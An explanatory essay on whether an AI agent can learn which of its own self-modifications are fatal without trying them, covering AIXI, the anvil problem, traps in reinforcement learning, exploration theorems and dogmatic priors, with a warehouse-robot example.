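# Can an Agent Learn Which of Its Own Self-Modifications Are Safe Without Experimenting on Itself?

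## The question and the ideas it rests on

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as an animal, a robot or a piece of software. Self-modification is any change that an agent's actions cause in its own program, memory, goals or hardware, whether or not the agent intends it. Some agents can change the parts of themselves that choose actions, and some of these changes would destroy them. Artificial intelligence theorists have asked how such an agent could learn which changes are fatal, since it wouldn't survive one to learn from it.

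Suppose a program that steers a warehouse robot is allowed to edit its own code. It drafts a shorter version of its memory manager, the routine that gives storage to the program's other parts and takes it back when they have finished. The new version should make the robot faster, but if it sometimes takes back storage that another part still needs, the program will crash, perhaps in the first second or perhaps after a week, and no part of it will be running to restore the old version. The program has replaced its route planner forty times and learned something from each failure, but it has never replaced its memory manager. Its logs can't contain a crash that it never recovered from, because it writes them only while it is running.

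The program can learn about this danger beforehand only from a source other than the trial. Its designers might have built it to avoid changing that routine. It might work up to the change through small, reversible steps, reason about the draft, or run the draft on a copy. It might also ask a better-informed advisor or observe what happened to other machines.

### Direct and indirect changes

Replacing the memory manager is a direct self-modification because the agent sets out to edit its own code. Programs have done this for decades. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, revised its own rules of thumb as it ran. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used Eurisko as his example of what to avoid. He worried that a program that changes itself in an ad hoc way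 has no stable properties that anyone could specify.

An indirect self-modification is an ordinary action that happens to affect the hardware or software the agent runs on. A robot that works too close to a furnace may damage its own circuit boards by overheating them. A program told to free disk space may delete its own settings file. Another reader of Bensinger's post, Adele_L, imagined a program that wants more computing power and starts reprogramming a powerful computer nearby, without realising that it is running on that computer. A rule against editing its own code would not stop the program unless it could also recognise which code was its own.

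The same kind of accident can happen to an agent's memory. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, observe that theoretical models usually give an agent unlimited computing resources and a perfect record of its history. A real agent's memory is part of the world, so events in the world can change it. They develop a formal framework for such agents and show, among other things, that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. If a change corrupts the warehouse robot's logs, it may also remove the evidence that anything changed.

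Self-modifications range from harmless to fatal. Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment in the code does not affect how the program runs. A bad route planner wastes an afternoon before the program restores the old one. Burning out a camera permanently blinds the robot, but it can still learn and act with its other sensors. A fatal modification leaves the agent unable to learn, act or correct the change. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how harmful it is, since one wrong character in the memory manager can cause fatal damage that even a thousand new lines in the route planner could not.

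Whether an edit is safe also depends on the setting. If a separate device monitors the robot and reinstalls yesterday's program whenever the robot stops responding, the same faulty draft delays the robot by only a few minutes.

Changes of goal don't fit well into this range. A program that rewrites its goals may still run, learn and act, and may even be technically able to change them back, but it no longer has a reason to. Such a change need not be fatal by the definition just given. Judged by the old goals, though, it can be worse than a crash, because the program is now working toward something else.

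### Policies, priors and exploration

Most of the formal work concerns reinforcement learners. A reinforcement learner receives a number, the reward, after each action and tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does after any history of actions and observations. Its prior is the probability it assigns to each possible world before it has any experience. Exploration means taking an action to learn from the result when the learner expects another action to bring more immediate reward.

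Bensinger gives a small example that contains all of these. An agent called Alice exchanges single digits, 0 or 1, with an environment called Everett, and she wants to receive 1s. Her prior gives a probability of 25 per cent to each of four possible Everetts: one that always answers 0, one that always answers 1, one that repeats her digit, and one that returns the opposite digit. Alice sends a 1 and receives a 1, which rules out the Everett that always answers 0 and the one that returns the opposite digit. The other two now have a probability of 50 per cent each. Both answer a 1 with a 1, so her best policy is to send 1 every time.

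Alice will therefore never learn which Everett she is dealing with. She could find out by sending a 0, which would be exploration, but she might lose one of the 1s she already receives, and knowing the answer could not get her anything better. What she can learn also depends heavily on her prior. If the real Everett is of a fifth kind that her prior leaves out, no amount of evidence will let her identify him, because updating on evidence never raises a probability that started at zero.

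AIXI is Alice's procedure on the largest possible scale. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it as an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce. It weighs them by simplicity. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long starts with the weight

w(q) = 2^(−ℓ(q)),

so each additional bit halves the weight, and a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1024 of the rival's weight. In every cycle AIXI receives an observation and a reward and discards the programs that predicted something else. It rescales the weights of the remainder, works out which policy would bring the most reward on average across them up to some horizon, and performs the first action of that policy. Then the cycle begins again.

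No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation never finishes. Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and gives each one time t per cycle. It is still too slow to use, because the work per cycle grows roughly as t × 2^l, which exceeds 10^300 steps for programs of 1,000 bits.

AIXI is useful for this question because it has unlimited time to compute. A real program that installs a disastrous memory manager may have had too little time to think. If AIXI would make the same mistake, the fault must lie in its experience, its prior, or the way the model divides the agent from the world. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, insists on distinguishing these faults. In a comment under that post, he contrasts an agent that injures itself because its prior is wrong with one that injures itself because it is new and has never seen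 anything dangerous happen, a problem that more data would help fix.

A long life need not correct a bad prior in AIXI. AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language in which it measures the length of a program, and different languages make different worlds look simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) finds that an agent acting on such a prior does not explore enough and retains the prior's bias indefinitely, which can cause serious malfunctions when the prior is bad. The paper suggests adding a component that makes the agent explore more. That is sensible for an agent choosing between route planners, but exploring might kill an agent choosing between memory managers.

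### Where the argument took place

The most detailed discussion of the question is in a series of posts that Bensinger wrote in early 2014 for LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The series includes *Bridge Collapse* (18 February) and *The Problem with AIXI* (18 March). Bensinger's criticism covered more than fatal accidents. He argued that AIXI is the wrong ideal for anyone who wants to build a real machine, because it treats its own thinking as outside the physical world, and he saw its trouble with self-modification as one result of this.

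Bensinger wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue. "Rob" speaks for Bensinger and for Yudkowsky, whose criticism of AIXI Bensinger was developing. "Xia" defends AIXI, and Bensinger warns that she is fictional and doesn't necessarily hold the views of Hutter or any other researcher. Xia proposes repairs such as better training, carefully chosen rewards and changes to the prior, and Rob looks for the flaw in each. Several of these repairs could equally be proposed for the warehouse robot's problem, so the dialogue is still of interest to people who don't plan to build AIXI.

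The argument remains informal. Near the end of the shorter version of *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia complains that Rob hasn't done the mathematics to show that his alternative would do any better, and Rob grants that the worry is completely reasonable. Bensinger also published anonymous comments on his drafts from three AIXI researchers. One called the dialogue far more thoughtful than the average criticism of AIXI. Another was less persuaded and objected that any learner, including a human, may not know that an act is deadly before doing it.

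A commenter who signed as V_V raised the same objection under *Bridge Collapse* and divided Bensinger's subject into two problems. The first is learning by reward and punishment in an unknown world where some mistakes are final. The second is choosing well when one's actions may modify oneself. V_V thought the second was easier, since computable relatives of AIXI can represent themselves as parts of the environment. V_V expected no fully general solution to the first and wrote that "you need some environment-specific prior or supervision". This division seems right, because a robot with a perfect diagram of its own circuits would still have to find out what happens when it swaps one of them.

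### What the agent would have to know beforehand

V_V's remark is easy to misread because "prior knowledge of danger" can mean several things. On the most demanding reading, somebody must list every hazard in advance. Bensinger believes that an AIXI-type agent does need such a list, because it can avoid having its parts removed only if its programmers have taught it to avoid the experiences they expect to precede the damage. He considers this a flaw in such agents. In the dialogue, Rob asks whether the programmers are supposed to work out every sequence of camera pixels that an agent might see just before it dies.

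They could not list every safe and deadly version of the memory manager either. Even a routine of 1,000 bits, tiny by the standards of real software, has 2^1000 possible versions, which is far too many to list. Yet a single rule, that the manager must never take back storage still in use, excludes an enormous number of them. So the agent needs a complete list only where it cannot apply general knowledge to its own case.

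A much weaker claim is that the agent needs some prior knowledge from which it can infer hazards. In its weakest form this is hard to dispute, since every learner needs some initial way to infer what it hasn't seen from what it has. Suppose the robot's program reads reports from 900 other machines that installed the same shorter memory manager, and all 900 crashed. Under a prior that treats each machine's fate as a separate toss of a fair coin, the reports change nothing, and the program still puts the chance of its own crash at one half. Under a prior on which all the machines share one unknown crash rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance of a crash on the next machine is (900 + 1)/(900 + 2), or about 99.9 per cent. Neither prior includes any information about memory managers, and the results differ only because the second prior assumes that the other machines are like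 the program's own.

V_V and Bensinger disagree about how specific the prior has to be. V_V thinks the agent needs either a prior fitted to its particular environment or a supervisor. Bensinger hopes for more from the general form of the agent's hypotheses, which should describe worlds that contain the agent as one physical thing among others, but he does not claim that this is enough. When Cyan, a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, wrote that his own children would have been maimed or killed without their parents' precautions, Bensinger agreed and added that an agent also needs large and representative data. Cyan's example is good evidence that a young learner needs outside help, but it doesn't show that the complete list is necessary, since the parents didn't have it.

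Another claim is that someone must make the fatal trial, though it need not be the agent. Much of what people know about deadly things fits this claim. For example, animals with too little fear of heights fell, and the survivors passed on their caution. Rob says he can draw conclusions about a class of minds that includes his own by seeing other people die, suffer brain damage or take drugs. He admits he could not predict in any detail how an untried hallucinogen would affect him, and would turn to experiments on people, mice or computers that simulate brains to find out.

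The claim is too strong as a general law. A programmer who reads the robot's draft and sees that it frees storage still in use can predict the crash even though no machine has ever run the draft. No doubt many programmers learned to look for this fault from earlier crashes, but anyone could also learn it by watching two parts of a program overwrite each other's data in a harmless test and reasoning from there. The claim is strongest for hazards that nobody can work out from milder experience, and the number of such hazards will differ from one kind of agent to another.

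An agent would still need a suitable prior even if it had many fatal trials to learn from. The 900 crashed machines provide many such trials, but a program that treats each machine as a separate coin toss learns nothing from them.

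## Why trial and error fails when a mistake is final

An agent that learns by trial and error accepts losses now because it expects to make up for them later by using what it learns. After a mistake that permanently disables it, the agent has no chance to do so. Theorists have proved in several ways that the usual guarantees for learning agents fail when such mistakes are possible, and the simplest proof needs only two possible worlds.

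### Two worlds and one irreversible choice

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent with two actions, *a* and *b*. In one world, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it takes *a*. If it ever takes *b*, it receives 0 forever, whatever it does afterward. The other world is the same with *a* and *b* swapped, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in.

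The state that gives a reward of 0 forever is a trap. Kosoy defines a trap by its effect on regret, the difference between the total reward the best policy for a world would have received and the total the agent received. Once the agent is in a trap, its regret grows in proportion to time. The usual formal test of whether an agent has learned its environment is whether its regret is sublinear, which means that it grows more slowly than time and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

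No policy passes that test in both of Kosoy's worlds. The best policy for each world earns 1,000 over 1,000 steps. An agent that starts with a earns 1,000 in one world and nothing in the other, an average of 500. Starting with b gives the same average. An agent that takes a with probability q can expect 1000q in one world and 1000(1 − q) in the other, which also average 500. The first action reveals which world the agent is in, but if that action was wrong, the agent can't use the information. Kosoy's own version discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, and the average regret is at least γ/2 of the attainable reward, which is close to half when γ is close to 1.

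The warehouse robot would be in this position if its old memory manager had stopped working and it had to install one of two drafts, knowing only that one of them would crash it permanently. More computing power wouldn't help, because the robot has no information that distinguishes the drafts, but better prior knowledge would. If reports from other machines made it 90 per cent likely that draft b was the fatal one, installing draft a would earn 900 on average, though the robot would still earn nothing if the reports were misleading.

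The example is older than Kosoy's paper. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits a nearly identical one to Hutter (2005), and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The 2025 paper also describes three ways around the problem: assuming that every error is recoverable, as most of learning theory does, giving the agent prior knowledge of the danger, or letting it ask for help.

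### Worlds without traps and worlds that restart

One form of the assumption is that the environment is ergodic, so that every state can be reached again from every other. The robot may knock over a shelf, but some sequence of actions will put the boxes back. Leike quotes a bound for such environments which shows how much depends on this. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret after t steps is at most proportional to

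d × S × √(A × t),

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d is the average number of steps that a policy needs to get from one state to any other. Dividing by t gives the average loss per step, which falls to a tenth of its value when t grows a hundredfold. If one of the states is a trap, however, no number of steps leads out of it. Then d is infinite and the bound promises nothing.

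Leike proves a similar result from a weaker assumption, which he calls recoverability. It compares an agent that follows the best policy from the start with one that follows the worst policy for a while and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if, as time goes on, the second agent's prospects after the switch approach those of the first. This assumption allows very bad mistakes, but the agent must still be able to switch policies.

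A fatal self-modification creates a problem for that requirement that an ordinary trap does not. A warehouse can be ergodic in its shelves, boxes and robot positions, meaning that a robot following a suitable policy can reach every position from every other. But if the robot's modification crashes its program, no program is left to follow a policy. Applying the theory to such a robot therefore requires counting the state of its program as part of the environment, which then contains a trap.

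The other form of the assumption is that the agent's life is divided into episodes, like games of chess, and that the agent returns to the starting position after each one. The monitoring device that reinstalls yesterday's program would do this for the robot. But the device has to be outside the part of the robot that the robot is changing, and it has to keep what the robot learned. If it restores yesterday's logs along with yesterday's program, the robot may install the same draft again tomorrow.

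Kosoy points out that some work on episodes does not reset the agent between them. It scores the agent in each episode against the best policy for that episode, given everything the agent did before. Suppose the robot crashes for good in its third week. No policy could earn anything from the fourth week on, so by this measure the robot loses nothing in any later week and finishes with an excellent record. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees across enough environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they include a phase of random exploration.

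### Agents that try everything

Sublinear regret may be too strict a standard, since an early mistake counts against the agent forever. A weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it still can. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that this standard is also dangerous.

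They measure an agent's prospects by its value, the discounted reward it can expect from now on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V*(h) for the value of the best policy after a history h, and V(h) for the value of the agent's own policy after the same history. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the history grows longer. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over its lifetime goes to 0. Both values start from where the agent is now. In a trap that pays nothing, V* and V are both 0, so a trapped agent meets the standard perfectly.

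Such agents exist, at least in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes one called Inq, which explores more often when it expects to learn more. Inq meets the strong standard in all computable environments, provided it does not become more farsighted over time.

The 2020 theorem rests on the "No Heaven" assumption, which excludes worlds where some course of action leads to a value approaching 1, meaning almost the highest possible reward from then on. The world may still give the highest reward now and then, even infinitely often. From this assumption, Cohen and his co-authors derive the "Try Everything" lemma. According to the lemma, if a situation keeps recurring and a strongly asymptotically optimal agent can recognise it, then with probability 1 the agent will carry out every computable course of action of finite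 length from that situation infinitely often.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the robot is idle every midnight and uses this time to test a risky edit exactly three times in its life. Now imagine a second world that behaves just like the real one until the robot tests the edit a fourth time, and then gives the highest reward forever. If the real world is computable, so is this one, because it only adds a counter. Since the robot never makes the fourth test, it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds. But in the second world a value of 1 is available every midnight, while the No Heaven assumption guarantees that the robot's actual value stays clearly below 1. The robot is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable world. The same argument rules out stopping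 after any other number of tests.

Suppose that some course of action, available again and again, has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent. The probability that the agent survives n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01, that is about 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000, and it goes to 0 as the attempts continue. The agent can therefore avoid destruction only if such opportunities cease. More generally, under the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. The paper calls an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated". This is no loss for a chess program, but an autopilot that can't crash the aircraft probably can't steer it either. The paper proves nearly the same result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, except that the opportunities may continue but become rare.

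Leike had already stated the dilemma: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." An agent that must do well in every possible world has to test every potential trap, because any of them might lead to a large reward. A co-author of the 2020 paper recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous.

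The theorem rules out a general-purpose exploration rule that assumes nothing about the world, finds the best course of action in every world, and keeps the agent both alive and capable. It describes what happens in the limit, so an agent could satisfy every condition and still run safely for a million years. It also doesn't apply to every agent that explores. The proof depends on the robot having to be ready for a world in which the fourth test of a risky edit brings endless reward, and an agent with grounds to dismiss such worlds need not keep testing. The word "incapacitated" is also stronger than the mathematics supports, since destruction could become inaccessible because engineers had made the agent's surroundings safe. Cohen and his co-authors respond to the theorem with an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, much as Kosoy's agent delegates doubtful actions to an advisor.

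### When exploring stops paying

The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. It explores only when it expects to gain by exploring, and Cohen and colleagues give a small example of how such an agent stops exploring. At every step the agent can take action 0, which always gives a reward of 1/2, or action 1, which gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0. It spreads the other half over the possible values of i, with 1/4 for i = 0, 1/12 for i = 1, 1/24 for i = 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

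An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 once, at step 0. With probability 1/4 the action pays, the agent keeps taking it, and its value is 1. With probability 3/4 the agent receives nothing for one step and then returns to action 0, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Altogether the trial is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875,

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

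Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every i up to 100 and leaves a probability of only 1/103 that the action will ever pay. Even if one assumes that it would pay at once in all the remaining cases, another trial is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 that the agent gets by staying with action 0. So it never tries again. If action 1 does start to pay at step 150, the agent will earn half of what it could have earned for the rest of its existence. According to Leike, Laurent Orseau named this the "good enough effect" and proved that no such Bayesian agent is asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. Cohen and his co-authors consider it reasonable behaviour in view of what happens to agents that keep exploring.

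In this example, the agent loses half a unit of reward when a trial fails. If a failure were fatal, the agent would receive nothing afterwards, and the trial at step 0 would be worth only 0.25. An expected-reward maximiser would then refuse even the first trial, although a success would double the reward it receives.

### How much risk a change is worth

The same comparison gives a general rule. Let V be the value of everything the agent can still expect if it leaves itself alone. An untested change multiplies this value by 1 + g if it works, and it kills the agent with probability p. If death is worth 0, the change has an expected value of (1 − p)(1 + g)V, and it pays only if

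(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, that is, p < g/(1 + g).

For a 10 per cent improvement, g is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement justifies a risk of just under 1 per cent, and a doubling justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent. In the fatal version of the last example, success would have doubled the agent's income but the risk was 75 per cent, so the agent was right to refuse.

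For agents whose value has a ceiling, the rule becomes stricter as they do better. If the value can't exceed 1 and currently stands at v, no change can multiply it by more than 1/v, so the formula gives a threshold of 1 − v. An agent that already gets 90 per cent of the maximum should never accept more than a 10 per cent risk of death, however promising the change, while an agent that gets 5 per cent could accept a risk of up to 95 per cent if the change were good enough.

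The rule also treats the agent's own future as the only loss when it dies. A robot that crashes while carrying a heavy load might injure someone. If its designers count the harm from such a crash as a further loss of D times V, the threshold falls to g/(1 + g + D). With g = 0.1 and D = 10, it falls from about 9 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

Small risks add up when an agent modifies itself often. Suppose it makes fifty changes, each of which improves its future value by 10 per cent and carries a 2 per cent risk of death, well below the 9 per cent threshold. The probability of surviving all fifty is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. If the agent survives, its future value is 1.1^50, or about 117, times the original, so the expected value of the series is about 43 times the original. An agent that maximises expected reward will therefore accept every change and will probably be dead by the end.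 An owner of a thousand such robots could be content with the roughly 364 that remain. Someone who has only one robot and needs it to keep running should limit the total risk rather than judge each change separately.

All of this assumes that p is known, but the robot has no record of its own from which to estimate p for a new memory manager.

### Declining every change

If the robot can't estimate the risk, it could refuse to modify itself. Kosoy's example has no equivalent option because both actions are untested, but the robot usually has an old program that works.

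In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that sees an input in each round and either acts or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward of at most 1, but that reward can be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that acting is beneficial on familiar inputs, and the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing, because it never sees the reward it would have received for acting.

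They prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if inputs can be unfamiliar enough. But they also prove that caution can't always succeed. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the familiar ones. In one possible world acting yields a reward of 1 every time, and in the other it yields 1 − L × T. With T = 1,000 and L = 1, acting once in the bad world loses 999, while abstaining throughout in the good world forgoes 1,000. If both worlds are equally likely, an agent that ever acts loses at least 499.5 on average, and one that never acts loses 500. Abstaining removes the danger of death, but as in Kosoy's example, the agent loses about half of what it could have earned whatever it does.

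The agent can do better where some inputs are close to familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only in a trusted region and avoids the parts where it already has evidence of harm. For any fixed distribution of inputs, its regret grows more slowly than time, though the bound becomes much weaker as the number of input dimensions increases. The bound relies on similar inputs having similar results. Programs often break that condition, as the single wrong character in the memory manager shows, so the robot would need a better measure of similarity than the number of characters it changes.

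Declining also carries risk outside the model, because a program that refuses every change also refuses repairs. Suppose the old memory manager has a slow leak that gives it a probability q of a fatal failure. Then the new version is worth installing if (1 − p)(1 + g) > 1 − q, which raises the highest acceptable p to (g + q)/(1 + g). With g = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the robot should accept a risk of up to about 13.6 per cent.

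The larger gap is accidental change, such as the damage a robot does to its circuit boards by working near a furnace. An agent can't decline a change it doesn't recognise. A rule broad enough to prevent accidental changes would have to forbid any action that might affect the agent's hardware, memory or files, which is nearly every action a physical agent can take. Even standing still would break the rule if the robot were beside the furnace. The safe option in Liaw and Plaut's model is safe by assumption, but an agent in the real world would have to find out which of its options, if any, are safe.

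### A prior that forbids exploration for good

An agent may also decline because of its prior, which may be wrong. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter construct "dogmatic" priors, which can be built around any computable policy, however poor. For every ordinary environment, the prior includes a copy that behaves identically as long as the agent follows the policy and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. The copies receive a total weight of 1 − ε, and the ordinary environments receive only ε. AIXI with this prior will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than ε reward from doing so.

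The proof takes two steps. While the agent follows the policy, each environment and its copy produce exactly the same observations, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other, and the proportion stays at ε to 1 − ε. If the agent departs from the policy, it expects at most 1 in the ordinary environments and 0 in the copies, which makes at most

ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε.

With ε = 0.01, an agent that earns 2 per cent of the maximum would rather keep it than try anything else.

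Leike works out how this affects simple tasks. If an agent receives 1 for every binary digit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third digit right, the agent will go on earning 1/3 per digit, although random guessing would earn 1/2. In a choice among slot machines, it can stay forever at any machine that pays something. An agent that cares only about its next reward avoids this problem because the threat of endless zeros doesn't affect its choices, but it wouldn't plan for its own survival either.

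The prior need not look extreme to stop AIXI from exploring. It depends on the choice of programming language, so Leike can calculate how much a language has to favour the copies. The language has to add at most log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, to the description of each ordinary environment, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The reverse direction is less alarming, because describing the dogmatic language in an ordinary one takes more bits the more complicated the chosen policy is. Leike suggests treating such languages as unnatural, though he knows of no accepted definition of a natural one.

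A dogmatic prior might lead the warehouse robot to expect endless failure after any edit to its own code, even a spelling correction. If nine hundred other machines installed the new memory manager and ran perfectly, the robot would still expect its own installation to be fatal, because the copied worlds contain the same nine hundred reports. Forced exploration would overcome this fear, but it would also overcome well-founded ones, and the prior itself doesn't distinguish between the two. A dogmatic prior can keep an agent at a bad slot machine, and for the same mathematical reason it can keep an agent alive if the policy it protects happens to avoid every real trap.

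## Whether an agent can represent its own destruction

An agent that maximises expected reward calculates the reward it expects from each action under each of its hypotheses, then weights the results by probability. The calculation leaves out any outcome that no hypothesis predicts. Suppose the warehouse robot considers only three effects that the new memory manager might have: it makes the robot 10 per cent faster (probability 0.6), makes no difference (0.3) or makes it 5 per cent slower (0.1). The robot expects a gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 5.5 per cent and installs the memory manager. It would do so even if the memory manager were certain to crash the robot, and thinking for longer would not change the estimate, because none of its hypotheses includes a crash.

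The robot doesn't need to understand death to avoid this. Suppose its third hypothesis is instead that it will receive no reward after the installation. It then expects 0.6 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.96 of its present reward, so it keeps the old version. Cyan made a similar point about people in a comment under Bensinger's dialogue. Cyan can't grasp what it is like not to exist, but knows that a dead person no longer learns or acts, and thinks an AI needs to know only that. So it matters whether any of AIXI's hypotheses predict such an end, and how probable AIXI considers them.

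### The anvil problem

Fox's *Anvil Problem* quotes a March 2008 comment in which Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and its computable version AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He reasoned that neither agent can conceive of an outside event that changes its own computation.

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. None of these programs includes AIXI's own calculation. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will pick the best action at every later step, whatever has happened to its hardware. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

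Theorists call an agent that is separate from its environment Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. An embedded agent, by contrast, is a physical part of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys why good reasoning is hard to define for an embedded agent. Such an agent has to treat itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other, and its model of the world has to fit inside that world.

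In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience just after an anvil hit it. Rob can't say for certain, but he thinks that if AIXI had only ever been in a laboratory, it would probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed that its camera lens gets gritty, it might expect a clearer view once the camera was gone.

Knowing more about its hardware would not necessarily help AIXI. Xia suggests a scanner that reads AIXI's transistors and reports their states as observations. Rob replies that AIXI would learn to predict the reports but would still assume that its next action would follow from undamaged memories.

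Yudkowsky's prediction is stronger than this argument supports. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain from exploring, so it would need some reason to drop the anvil, such as the gritty lens. If the argument is right, AIXI has no reason to be careful, which is enough to make it a danger to itself around heavy objects.

### Adding death to the list of hypotheses

Xia first tries to repair the list of hypotheses by having the programmers delete every program in which good rewards continue after observations they recognise as signs of imminent death. As Rob objects, nobody can write down all those observations in advance.

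Her next repair avoids that difficulty. AIXI's programs normally output 0s and 1s. Xia adds a third symbol, 2, and calls it DEATH. She also removes every program that writes anything but 2 after its first 2, because otherwise AIXI could predict a 2 followed by more 0s and 1s. This rule is easy to state exactly, and it doesn't require anyone to know what death looks like through a camera. She then suggests a simpler version that adds programs that halt, since a halted program produces no more experiences.

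Rob accepts that AIXI could now represent death but argues that it would consider death far too improbable. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has observed so far would need an extra instruction to make it halt, and a condition to trigger that instruction when the anvil lands. If these take 20 bits, the halting program gets 2^(−20), or about one millionth, of the original program's weight. By the rule (1 − p)(1 + g) > 1, an improvement of just over 0.0001 per cent would then justify dropping the anvil.

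Experience wouldn't correct the ratio, because both programs predict the same observations until the anvil lands. Evidence therefore can't correct the agent's confidence, just as it can't correct an unfounded fear under a dogmatic prior.

Xia replies that a learner which has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should expect 2 and then zeros forever, so a permanent end can be the simplest continuation. Rob agrees about that sequence but says a real agent's history mixes good and bad experiences, and every run of zeros in it has so far ended. He asks her to imagine that her toaster keeps burning and cutting her one morning in implausible ways. She would hardly conclude that the universe will end if she tries the toaster again, and he argues that an agent like AIXI has no better reason to expect its own experiences to end.

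Cyan thought Rob had the program lengths backwards. A program that models the world accurately already includes anvils and broken circuits, so making the pictures continue after the anvil lands would take an extra clause that exempts one lump of metal from the laws that apply to everything else. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every program on AIXI's list has to treat that lump as special anyway, because actions go into it and observations come out of it.

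Both points seem right, so the answer depends on a detail of the program. If the program finds AIXI's next observation by reading whatever is at the camera's position in the modelled world, it will return meaningless data and an arbitrary reward after the anvil lands. If it instead searches the modelled world for a working camera, it will then search forever and return nothing, without needing extra bits for a halting instruction. Nobody has shown which kind of program is shorter, and no general method could decide this, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence of data.

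Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, pointed out in a later comment under Bensinger's dialogue that AIXI's list does contain programs that go on computing forever without producing further output. The probability of this approaches zero in the long run, but he saw no reason why it couldn't be the most plausible hypothesis in some situations. The claim that all of AIXI's hypotheses keep producing inputs is therefore false as stated. The simplicity objection still applies, because it concerns how much weight AIXI gives such hypotheses.

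### Inferring the danger from a model of the world

AIXI might also learn to protect its hardware without expecting its experiences to end. The commenter dankane imagined that AIXI discovers a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. AIXI could test the connection by making a small change to BRAIN when little depends on the result. Bensinger thought this scenario reasonable but replied that AIXI would still regard BRAIN as a useful tool, and that people experiment more freely on their tools than on themselves. But dankane thought the difference hardly mattered, because if AIXI believed that its actions reached the world only through BRAIN, it would expect to lose all influence on its rewards when BRAIN broke.

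V_V described hypotheses that come closer to self-modification. Some of the programs on AIXI's list stop responding to AIXI's actions after a certain point and use the actions of a subroutine called AGENT instead. If the last action that such a program responds to damages AGENT, the rewards fall. AIXI can therefore consider the possibility that a damaged version of itself will take over, but only by describing that version as part of the environment. Because AIXI is uncomputable, AGENT could only approximate it.

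Partial destruction could provide evidence for such hypotheses. itaibn0 proposed a case in which AIXI runs on several machines that are in different places and share their data. Whenever one is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. After losing three of four machines, it could reasonably expect the same to happen with the fourth. But itaibn0 allowed that AIXI might still misjudge other changes, such as cutting the cables between the machines.

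Wyeth also discussed the anvil problem with Hutter and roughly summarized his view. Hutter expects that the problem won't matter in practice, because an agent can watch its own actions through its camera, as a person sees their hand write on paper. It can then build a model of nearly all its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its action signals. A change to the robot's decision program would affect that part, so Hutter's answer applies better to the furnace than to the new memory manager.

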